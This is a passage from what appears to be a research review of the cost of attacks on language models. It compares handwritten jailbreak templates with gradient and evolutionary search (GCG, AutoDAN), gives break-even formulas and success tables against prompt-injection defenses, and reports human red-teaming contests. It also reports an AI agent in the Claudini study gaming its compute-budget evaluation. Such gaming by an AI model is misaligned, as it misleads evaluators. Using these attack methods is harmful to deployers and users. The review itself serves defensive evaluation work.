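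The deeply aligned model gives the clearest case for a long search. A thousand plain responses broke 9% of requests and five steps of GCG broke 4%, but 250 steps with 50 responses broke 52%. The same 250 steps broke just 4% when the target answered once. The search had raised the chance of success on many requests from almost nothing to a few percent, which helps an attacker who can ask 50 times. This fits Halder and colleagues' finding that optimized text makes repeated sampling succeed faster. On the model with circuit breakers, however, the long search did hardly better than repetition and used over 20 times as much compute.

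When each prompt takes more computation, it's best to sample more responses to it, as with Best-of-N in *Escaping Alignment*. In that paper's fitted model, the best number of responses per prompt rises from between one and two, when reading a prompt takes a tenth as much computation as writing a response, to about nine, when it takes four times as much. A GCG step takes more than 80 times as much computation as a response, so it's not surprising that the best plans for GCG use far more responses per prompt.

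### Handwritten starting points against gradient search

The same experiments allow a rough comparison with handwritten attacks, because AutoDAN starts its evolutionary search from handwritten templates. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded with 50 responses. Its GCG figures differ from those in the previous table because they come from a different set of results.

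| Attack | Gemma 3 1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 96% | 96% | 8% | 4% |
| GCG | 73% | 65% | 12% | 37% |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 84% | 68% | 13% | 54% |
| PAIR | 44% | 36% | 5% | 12% |

AutoDAN won easily on the two ordinary models, mainly because of its handwritten templates. Beyer and colleagues observe that the templates already worked very well at the first step on both models, and that further optimization barely changed the outcome. If the templates alone do about as well as the finished attack, sampling 50 responses to one template would succeed on roughly 96% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B and use about 200 TFLOPs, less than a single step of GCG.

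On the deeply aligned model, AutoDAN's handwritten templates were nearly useless, and gradient search succeeded on around ten times as many requests. REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that also learns from a judge's scores, did best. This is good evidence that a computationally intensive search can be worthwhile when the target resists known handwritten text. Other handwritten attacks might still have worked, since AutoDAN's templates date from 2023 and nobody adapted them to this model.

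Beyer and colleagues found that most of the searches did not improve their prompts much. They compared the prompts from each step with the first one, allowing 50 responses in every case. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved their prompts consistently. GCG mostly made refusals rarer, and did not make the responses more harmful once the model complied.

The judge's errors accumulate over repeated tries, so they could have exaggerated the benefit of sampling. Two people reviewed 400 responses that the judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on 59% of those from attacks with a single response, and on 54% of those where only one of many responses had counted as a success. Beyer and colleagues corrected for such errors, which lowered GCG's score on Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 62% with 50 responses, and from 32% to 25% with one.

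That correction is probably too small. Applying the 59% directly would reduce 32% to 19%, not 25%. The correction for 50 responses also appears to treat the judge's mistakes as independent, although a judge that misgrades one response to a request may well misgrade others. Sampling's advantage is too large for these errors to explain fully, but the exact success rates are uncertain.

### Better optimizers at equal compute

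GCG dates from 2023, and newer searches make better use of the same compute. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 existing methods, most of them related to GCG, with a fixed FLOPs budget for each. The researchers then had AI agents write and test new search algorithms. One target was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a filter that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. An attack on it succeeds if the filter classifies a harmful request as safe.

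The best existing method, I-GCG, succeeded on 19 of 40 requests (47.5%). In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded on 30 (75%) and 32 (80%). A gain of 13 requests out of 40 is too large to plausibly be due to chance alone. But the researchers picked the method from each run that scored highest on those same 40 requests, so the 80% is probably somewhat inflated. The new methods were also developed against this filter, while the existing ones were not.

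A second experiment avoids that problem. The agents developed methods on three unrelated models, using the artificial task of forcing each model to output random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best new methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing method succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. So the agents had found better ways of searching, not just a weakness in one filter.

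The budgets are large compared with the cost of templates:

| Test | Budget per attack, in FLOPs | In TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Templates to 50% on the final Tulu3-8B | 2.57 × 10¹³ | 25.7 |
| *Claudini*, developing attacks on the filter | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 |
| *Claudini*, random tokens and the 8B SecAlign model | 10¹⁷ | 100,000 |
| *Claudini*, final test on the filter | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 300,000 |
| *Claudini*, prompt injection on the 70B SecAlign model | 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 |

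The compute budget for the final test on the filter is nearly 12,000 times what the templates needed on Tulu3. The targets and tasks differ, so this ratio compares the amount of compute, not the efficiency of the attacks. The budget is not unusually large for a gradient-based attack. Based on the compute per step that Beyer and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B, a full 500-step GCG run takes about 165,000 TFLOPs.

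Enforcing an equal compute budget was also difficult. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent started to game the evaluation. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and began new searches from the best suffix of earlier ones. The FLOPs count for these new searches left out the computation that had produced the starting suffix, so they appeared to use less than they did. These tricks improved the agent's score during development but did not help on new requests.

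*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) shows one way to include attacks that need little computation in a test like this. It gave prompt-based attacks as many tries as would fit in the compute used by a white-box method, and the white-box method did as well or better. That method changes the model's internal activity instead of its input, so it works only on a copy that the attacker controls and isn't a jailbreak in the sense used here. But the same rule would work for comparing templates with gradient search.

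*Claudini* has no handwritten attack among its 33 baselines, so it can't show whether the improved searches beat handwritten attacks at equal compute. On a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, 300,000 TFLOPs would be enough to generate about 79,000 responses to handwritten prompts. An attacker would rarely need that many against an ordinary model. Handwritten prompts might all fail against a target that resists every known template, and only then would the larger compute budget for search clearly be justified.

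## When does the up-front cost of optimization pay off?

A search that takes thousands of times as much computation as sending a template once can still take less computation overall if the attacker reuses its result often enough. Most of the comparisons so far counted a new search for every request, but an attacker who finds one text that works on many requests has to search only once.

### The break-even point

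Let $F$ be the fixed cost of developing an attack and $c$ its marginal cost per success, including failed tries. After $n$ successes, the attacker has spent $F + nc$. An optimized and a handcrafted attack have cost the same when

$$F_{\text{opt}} + n\,c_{\text{opt}} = F_{\text{hand}} + n\,c_{\text{hand}}$$

and solving for $n$ gives the break-even point:

$$n^* = \frac{F_{\text{opt}} - F_{\text{hand}}}{c_{\text{hand}} - c_{\text{opt}}}$$

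The optimized attack is cheaper beyond $n^*$ successes, provided that its marginal cost per success is lower. If it costs more to develop and no less per success, it is always more expensive. When both attacks are fixed texts, each use takes one call at the same price, so the optimized text can save money only by succeeding more often.

Suppose a spoiler website wants film endings from the cinema's chatbot and doesn't mind which films they come from. Each call costs 2 cents. A handwritten prompt takes $50 worth of work and succeeds on 20% of calls, so each ending costs 10 cents. An optimized prompt takes $500 worth of computing and work and succeeds on 80% of calls, so each ending costs 2.5 cents. The break-even point is

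$$n^* = \frac{500 - 50}{0.10 - 0.025} = 6{,}000 \text{ endings}$$

For 100 endings, the website would pay $60 with the handwritten prompt and $502.50 with the optimized one. For 20,000 endings, it would pay $2,050 and $1,000, respectively.

The break-even point also depends on what the attacker asks for. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. If the handwritten prompt cost five times as much per ending, the website would break even after about 950 endings instead of 6,000.

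### When a patch comes first

Suppose the website collects 500 endings a day, so the search would pay for itself on day 12, but the developer blocks both prompts after day five. The 2,500 endings collected by then cost $300 with the handwritten prompt and $562.50 with the optimized one, so the search has lost money.

If the website has to develop a new prompt after every patch, it pays the fixed cost again each time. Its average cost per success is then

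$$\frac{F}{L} + c$$

where $L$ is the number of successes that a prompt yields before it stops working. With $L = 2{,}500$ for both prompts, an ending costs 12 cents by hand and 22.5 cents by search. But the two prompts may not last equally long. If the developer blocked each handwritten prompt after fewer than 400 endings, and optimized prompts still lasted for 2,500, the optimized ones would be cheaper.

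### One text for many requests

A universal attack is a single text that works on many requests. Templates are written to be universal, but GCG usually starts over for each request. Run that way, GCG used about 20 times as much compute as templates to succeed on half of the requests on the final Tulu3 model, so more requests would have widened the gap.

GCG can also tune one suffix on many requests together. In *Don't Say No*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) rate learned universal suffixes as slow to train but needing no extra computing time when used. Handwritten attacks are quick to prepare and also need no extra computing time, while attacks that revise each request with a language model take extra time on every request.

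By these ratings, slow training is worthwhile only if the resulting text succeeds more often. Zhou and colleagues think it does, and rate the power of handwritten attacks as low. That 2024 rating does not hold for all handwritten attacks, since CodeAttack has a success rate of 90.7% with eight templates.

GCG and a modified version of it both produced highly reusable suffixes. With one response per request, both methods reached nearly 100% success on Vicuna and Mistral models. Suffixes tuned on one public set of requests also worked on other sets.

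Finding a good universal suffix can take more than one run, however, because repeated runs produced suffixes of different quality. GCG's loss also doesn't reliably identify the best suffix. When Zhou and colleagues sampled 50 suffixes from the last step of a run, the one with the lowest loss did not succeed most often. An attacker would have to test the candidates on real requests, and testing 50 suffixes on 100 requests each takes 5,000 responses. Zhou and colleagues' modified loss did identify the best suffix in the example they show, which would avoid most of that testing.

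The earlier compute figures for Llama-3.1-8B give a rough estimate of how many times an optimized suffix must be used before it saves more compute than the search took. A 500-step GCG run takes about 165,000 TFLOPs, and a response takes 3.8. The table favors optimization by assuming that one run finds a suffix that always works and that the handwritten template is less reliable. It also assumes that writing the template takes no compute.

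| Template's success rate per call | TFLOPs saved per success | Successes needed to repay the search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8 | about 43,000 |
| 10% | 34 | about 4,800 |
| 1% | 376 | about 440 |
| 0.1% | 3,796 | about 43 |

A real universal search would take longer to make up for the compute it uses, because it has to score every candidate on several requests. Optimization therefore makes up for its compute quickly only where handwritten text almost never works.

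The attacker's working time may cost more than the computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 GPU-hours to run GCG for up to ten steps on 200 requests, compared with 0.5 to 1 GPU-hours for templates or PAIR. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, even the longest of those runs costs $20, which is probably less than an hour of a skilled person's time.

### Searching on one model and attacking another

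In a transfer attack, the attacker runs the search on an open model and sends the result to a closed one. Each use then takes a single call to the closed model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and tested them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. GCG succeeded on 99% of the requests on the small model within ten steps, but the suffixes worked for only 15% of the requests on the larger model. Success rose over the first few steps and then leveled off. At a 15% success rate, the spoiler website would pay 13.3 cents per ending, compared with 10 cents using the handwritten prompt, so the transferred suffix would never recover its up-front cost.

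Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the target's robustness limit transfer, and that more compute would not help. The stopping rule may also have limited it. In their other runs, the search stops at the first success, which took fewer than two steps on average on the small model. If the transfer test used the same rule, most suffixes received almost no tuning, and allowing ten steps made no difference to them. Suffixes from a longer search, or from a search on a model more like the target, might transfer better.

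The paper is also inconsistent about which model the suffixes came from. Its methods section names Tulu3-8B after preference training, but its results name the small Qwen model. The numbers fit the Qwen model much better. The paper reports an average gain in risk of 0.0049 per TFLOP, but a 15% success rate from a search that takes around 500 TFLOPs, as it does on the Tulu model, would give only about 0.0003.

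Boreiko and colleagues had more success with transfer. They used GCG and random search to tune prompts for 50 requests on Llama-2-7B, then sent them to three GPT models and three large open models. Many of the prompts worked. Llama-3.1-405B resisted them best of the six. Hermes 3, which has the same base model but no safety training, was more vulnerable, so size alone doesn't explain the resistance.

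Some of that transfer may have come from the handwritten part of the random-search prompts, a template by Andriushchenko and colleagues that works on GPT-3.5 Turbo even without a search. GCG's prompts contain no such template, so they are better evidence that optimized text itself can transfer.

### The labor hidden in published attacks

Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak copied from a look-up table counts as zero FLOPs. That estimate is about right for someone copying the prompt, but far too low for finding a new one.

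The problem affects their own comparison. They ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests, and gave every model the protective system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) written for Llama 2. One of the attacks was BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token and keeps the most promising versions. They also tested their filter for unusual text, first on the original attacks and then on versions adapted to pass it. These are the average success rates:

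| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper prints 9% for GCG with the filter, but that is the sum of its ten results. Their average is 0.9%.)

Random search also did best for the compute it used, and Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching over tokens clearly outperforms attacks that rely on a language model. But random search started from text prepared in advance, which GCG did not have, and the FLOP count excludes the work of preparing that text.

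The ready-made start probably doesn't explain the whole lead. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues used search to raise the success rate of templates from the same source, from 8% to 100%. AutoDAN also starts from ready-made prompts, yet it scored 2% on that model in this comparison, against 97% for random search. AutoDAN's score depends heavily on the test conditions, though, since Beyer and colleagues got 96% from it on the same model with 50 responses per request. Boreiko and colleagues would have needed to run the template alone under their own conditions to separate its contribution from the search's.

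Copying also weakens defenses that work mainly by increasing the compute needed for the search. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own probabilities to spot unusual text. On Llama-2-7B, adapted random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests against either filter, but the median compute rose from 51,700 to 234,000 TFLOPs with the second. They argue that the second filter gives a false sense of robustness. If one attacker runs the longer search and publishes a reusable result, everyone else can use it without repeating the search.

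### How long do published attacks keep working?

If developers soon patch ready-made texts, as Boreiko and colleagues expect, $L$ in the earlier formula is small, and attackers have to keep spending resources on new texts.

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks under eight defenses and found that those they class as heuristic could achieve high success rates but were easy to stop. Their classes don't correspond exactly to handcrafted and optimized attacks. The finding shows that defenses against heuristic attacks exist, but a developer still has to deploy them.

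Patches can also block optimized text more effectively than handwritten text. In the table above, the filter stopped nearly all of the original random-search and GCG attacks but hardly affected PAIR. Adapting the attacks recovered most of the lost success, but an attacker would have to run another search.

But developers may have reasons not to install such a filter. It rejected only one of the 300 harmful requests in English, but 29% of them in German translation and 69% in Finnish. Because the filter measures how unusual the wording is, it would probably block many harmless messages in those languages too.

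A published jailbreak can keep working on later versions of the model it was written for. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It worked on 100% of harmful requests across chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber and terrorism topics, all of which the model had refused when asked directly. The jailbreak transferred from one version of the model to the next far more successfully than the GCG suffixes transferred to Qwen3-8B.

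The copied jailbreak took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time. Struppek and colleagues also tested two other handwritten attacks, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The extra time did not increase the success rate, so no amount of reuse would make up for it. The 15 minutes exclude the original author's work on the jailbreak, which a FLOP count would also leave out.

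One surviving jailbreak doesn't show how long published attacks usually last. To measure that, researchers would have to run a collection of old attacks on each new model, including those that no longer work. But the DeepSeek result does show that a new model doesn't necessarily make an old attack useless.

A second FAR.AI test, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), tried a single reusable text on a current model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests. With the same short text added to each request, the rate rose to as much as 99.4%.

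How long such a text keeps working depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A developer can patch the version it hosts but, as Struppek and colleagues point out about DeepSeek, it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A text that works on those copies will work on them indefinitely. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would let people download such copies, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

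Unlimited reuse should favor optimization, because the attacker can spread the cost of a search over any number of uses. But a search can barely improve a text that already works 99.4% of the time. At the spoiler website's prices, even a perfect optimized prompt would save about a hundredth of a cent per success, so the attacker would need roughly 3.7 million successes to recover the extra $450.

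An attacker has more to gain from optimization on models that resist known attack text. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models are closed, so an attacker can't run a gradient search on them directly, and their developers can block an attack text as soon as they notice it.

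## For prompt injection, do templates, automated search or people succeed with fewer attempts?

Automated search succeeds in far more scenarios than the fixed template researchers usually compare it with, often within a few dozen attempts. In one direct comparison, people did better than the search, but many people worked on each scenario while the search ran once. There is less evidence about handwritten injections in general because many tests use a single old template.

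### What an attempt costs

Most injection tests use an agent, a language model that can act through tools such as an email account or a web browser. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, such as sending money to the wrong account. Success is easier to count than for jailbreaks because a program can check whether the agent took that action. The check can still be wrong, and in a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human judges had to rule on appeals.

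An attempt is one run of the agent with the attacker's text planted in something it reads. A run can include several calls to the target model, so an attempt usually takes more calls than using a jailbreak template once.

Real attackers often get less feedback than attackers in a test. For example, someone who plants an instruction in an online film review for a cinema's chatbot to read never sees the chatbot's conversations with customers, so they can't tell whether the instruction worked or how to reword it. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) points out that every failed attempt also risks detection.

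An attacker with access to a similar agent can practice on it and plant only the finished text. That text may have to work the first time, and even text that has worked before can fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many successful injections did not work reliably when repeated on the same models.

### Twelve defenses under attack

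In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses, ten against prompt injection and two (RPO and Circuit Breakers) against jailbreaks. Most of the defenses' designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

| How the defense works | Defense | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
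| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | Search | 96% |
| A filter for suspicious text | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| A filter for suspicious text | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
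| A filter for suspicious text | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| A filter for suspicious text | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | MELON | Search | 89% |
| A check hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | over 80% |

(The search results are for Gemini-2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a model in its own right. The Data Sentinel figure is the accuracy with which the target performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

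In each round of the evolutionary search, a language model reads some earlier injections and the agent's reactions, then writes eight new injections. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no rating would not show which failures came close to succeeding. The search stops after 800 queries per scenario.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model makes five consecutive tries at each case and receives the response and a score after each try. It does this in 32 separate sessions, for a total of 160 tries per case. At one point it learned to raise its score on StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, so the higher score was weak evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude any like this.

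Knowing how a defense works also helped. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded on 76% of scenarios without that knowledge and 95% with it. The table can't be used to rank the attacks, though, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants wrote injections one at a time, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether they had succeeded. Nobody told them that some agents had defenses. At least one participant beat every challenge.

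The share of contest submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a defense. In 17 of 30 model-defense pairs, a larger share succeeded with the defense than without it. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, for example, the share was 28.8% without a defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. Participants differed in skill, and the prizes rewarded short injections, so people who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

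### One fixed template against a search

AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024, simulates agents that handle tasks such as office work and travel. It comes with a fixed template that testers can fill with any attacker's goal. Nasr and colleagues compared this template with their search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

| Target | Added defense | Template | Search | Median queries to success |
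|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The template got one attempt per scenario and the search got up to 800, so part of the gap comes from trying more often. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, half of the successes came within 13 queries, which is less than two full rounds of eight candidates, so the search had little feedback from failures to use. Much of its advantage on that model may come from writing several texts for each scenario instead of reusing one general text. On GPT-5 Mini, the typical success took about eight rounds, so feedback probably mattered more.

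Two 2026 studies found the same pattern with fewer attempts. One of them, *BrowseSafe++*, tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. Searches that started from the original text and made up to 64 attempts raised the success rate to 31% on Claude Sonnet 5, 65% on GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% on the other five.

*IterInject* (2026) used feedback to revise injections against four models. Only 19 of its 635 successes came from the starting text, and the average success took about three attempts. That average may be one too low. The paper counts the starting text as the first attempt, but its average of 1.62 attempts on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is impossible under that count, because 229 of the 237 successes on that model took at least two.

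### What the medians leave out

The medians in the AgentDojo table cover only the scenarios where the search succeeded. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the search failed on 53% of scenarios after 800 queries, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800 queries, not the 73.5 in the table.

Failed searches also account for most of the queries on GPT-5 Mini without a defense. The search succeeded in 60 of the 80 scenarios and used 800 queries on each of the other 20. Those 16,000 queries come to about 267 per success, not counting the queries in successful searches.

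In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reproduced this search with Qwen3.6-27B as the target. They compared the original model with two hardened versions, one trained with the older Meta-SecAlign method and the other with their own.

| Version of Qwen3.6-27B | Template | Search, up to 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign training | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO training | 0.0% | 8.8% |

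The search shows that Meta-SecAlign training barely helped against an attacker who can adapt, although both kinds of training look successful when tested with the template alone.

Chen and colleagues report that their training raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 109 to 227, which understates the improvement because it leaves out failures. The search succeeded on seven of 80 scenarios and failed on 73. Counting 800 queries for each failure, the total is

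$$\frac{7 \times 227 + 73 \times 800}{7} \approx 8{,}600 \text{ queries per success}$$

The same calculation gives roughly 300 queries per success without the new training. The training therefore increased the number of queries needed per success by a factor of more than 25, rather than two.

The average cost, again counting only successful attacks, rose from $5.92 to $34.90. But attacks are getting cheaper to run. When less expensive models write and judge the injections, a full search of all 80 scenarios costs under $200, or about 0.3 cents per attempt, even if every attempt fails.

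### People against the same search

Nasr and colleagues compared human participants with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both attacked. The participants collectively broke all 29, and the best participant used as few as 50 queries. The search broke 69% of them within 800 queries.

The comparison counts a scenario as broken at a given budget if any participant broke it within that budget, so the budget appears to apply to each person separately. If 100 people make 50 attempts each, they make 5,000 attempts in total, over six times the search's maximum. A large group can also break a scenario that each member would probably fail to break alone.

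The search had only one run per scenario. Its results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help it considerably. One long run isn't a good substitute, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

Comparing the search with individuals removes the advantage people get from attacking as a group, but only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The best participant's lead is only about two scenarios, since 69% is 20 out of 29 and 22 out of 29 would be 76%. Choosing the best of three people after seeing their results also favors the human side.

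Other differences worked against the participants. To score in the contest, they had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the search only had to make it complete the attacker's. Nasr and colleagues count human successes by the looser rule in their main results, but participants had been working toward the stricter one. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. A fairer test would give each person the same number of attempts at every scenario, and give the search as many independent runs as there are people.

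### Is the old template a fair test of handwriting?

A search that beats AgentDojo's template has beaten only a single text, which has been public since 2024. Developers have had time to train their models against that text, and a person attacking a new model would probably try others too. Damianakis and Psounis found that the template succeeded on 10.4% of scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% on Claude Haiku 5.5. They argue that as models improve, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its templates are.

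Newer fixed texts can do much better. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tried seven templates on 130 AgentDojo scenarios and counted a scenario as a success if any of the seven worked. The templates succeeded on 90.0% of scenarios on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 83.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50.8% on Kimi-K2.6. On Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they succeeded on 1.5% or less.

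But an AI coding agent helped create these seven templates. It proposed and tested more than 30 texts, drawing on published injections, and the researchers kept the seven that worked most consistently. The tests therefore compare a search done before the attack with one done during it, and are weaker evidence of whether a person or a program writes better injections.

Contest entries are better evidence about injections written by people. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 injections that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and replayed them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Injections that had worked on the least resistant models rarely worked on the most resistant ones. One text, reused with small changes, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

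Those replays needed only one attempt each, while the AgentDojo template succeeded 0% to 35% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The scenarios and models differ, and Dziemian and colleagues replayed only injections that had already worked once. Finding those injections took thousands of attempts. Still, an attacker who already has a collection of good handwritten injections needs far fewer attempts than the AgentDojo template's results suggest.

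Handwritten templates and automated search also work well together. Damianakis and Psounis compared several automated attackers on Qwen3.6-35B, giving each the same amount of compute. Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacker model in advance, did best. A version of AutoPI that starts from the AgentDojo template and keeps rewriting it came second, so the template was a useful starting point even though it rarely worked alone.

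Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also applied search to three of the seven newer templates, using reinforcement learning to add a short suffix, with 200 tries for each combination of model, task and attacker's goal. On a set of banking and office scenarios, average success rose from 46% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 14% to 28% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 2% to 6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Do the 2026 contests change the picture?

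Dziemian and colleagues held a contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or once per 31 attempts on average. The success rate ranged from about one in 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro to one in 200 on Claude Opus 4.5.

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt and as a success. Participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and one in eight of those succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid its action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions, so the success rate was 8.5%.

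The contest average of 31 attempts and the search median of 13 don't show that people need more attempts than a search, because the median leaves out failed searches, while the average includes every failed attempt by every beginner. Effort was also very uneven. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of reusable injections, four of which each came from a single participant.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues used a smaller, more skilled group of seven paid experts, who spent 144 hours attacking agents that handle banking tasks, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 submissions, 386 worked on at least one model, or one in 7.5. Each submission cost about $7, over 2,000 times the lowest price that Chen and colleagues give for an automated attempt.

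The researchers then replayed all 386 successful texts on 42 scenarios and pooled them with the injections from their automated attacks. These are the results for ordinary text input:

| Target | Human-written injections | Human and automated injections pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

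The automated attacks added a lot on GPT-5.4 mini and nothing on the other three models. Of these four models, the automated search had run only on GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the attacks on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used texts developed for other models. The Claude Haiku 4.5 result also depends on an unusual system prompt that instructed the agent not to ask for clarification. Without that prompt, the agent often put off vague financial requests, and no attack succeeded in the reported trials.

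The attacker had hundreds of tries per scenario, so these rates don't measure how often a single human-written injection works. But they show that an evaluation with only one kind of attacker can greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

Developers have also begun to report how success rates rise with more attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of working, the rate at 100 attempts would be 99%, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others, as with jailbreaks.

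The type of task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in one coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With the safeguards, the latter rate fell to 57.1%.

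Different companies' figures rarely measure the same thing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks, while Anthropic reported a 31.5% success rate per attempt for an attacker that adapted to its model in 129 browser environments. VentureBeat explains that these figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI's test resembles a template test, while Anthropic's resembles a search.

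Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed, and warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. If the attempts had all been equally good, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about 0.05% per attempt, but they would be much weaker evidence about an attacker with a better method.

Attacks that use the same number of attempts can also need very different amounts of computing time. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that, including training, one AutoPI attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other automated attackers. A full AutoPI run of 529 attempts therefore takes about as much GPU time as 22 to 109 attempts by the others.

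Human and automated attacks are also becoming harder to separate. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its human contests, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Shade's success rate therefore partly reflects the work of the people who found those techniques, but a count of its attempts doesn't include that work.

Human knowledge can also make a search more efficient by narrowing it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes how Google's researchers measure resistance as the share of scenarios in which a model withstands a given number of adaptive attempts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood 150 attempts in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one known technique.

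## How much human time and money does it take to break a guarded model?

Published figures for the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a field, range from ten minutes of an expert's work to thousands of hours. In July 2026, FAR.AI's testing tool found one at an average cost of $58 on the weakest of four leading models, and found none on two of the others. Human attackers cost little when a known trick still works. On the best-guarded models, whether people or automated attacks cost less depends on wages and on who paid to develop the attack.

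### Why human effort is hard to count

A target call counts the same whoever makes it, but an expert can achieve far more in an hour than a beginner can. Timing an attack also leaves out the time the attacker previously spent learning. If a customer spends a month learning a trick and then uses it to get a film's ending out of a cinema's chatbot in five minutes, someone timing the attack would record five minutes.

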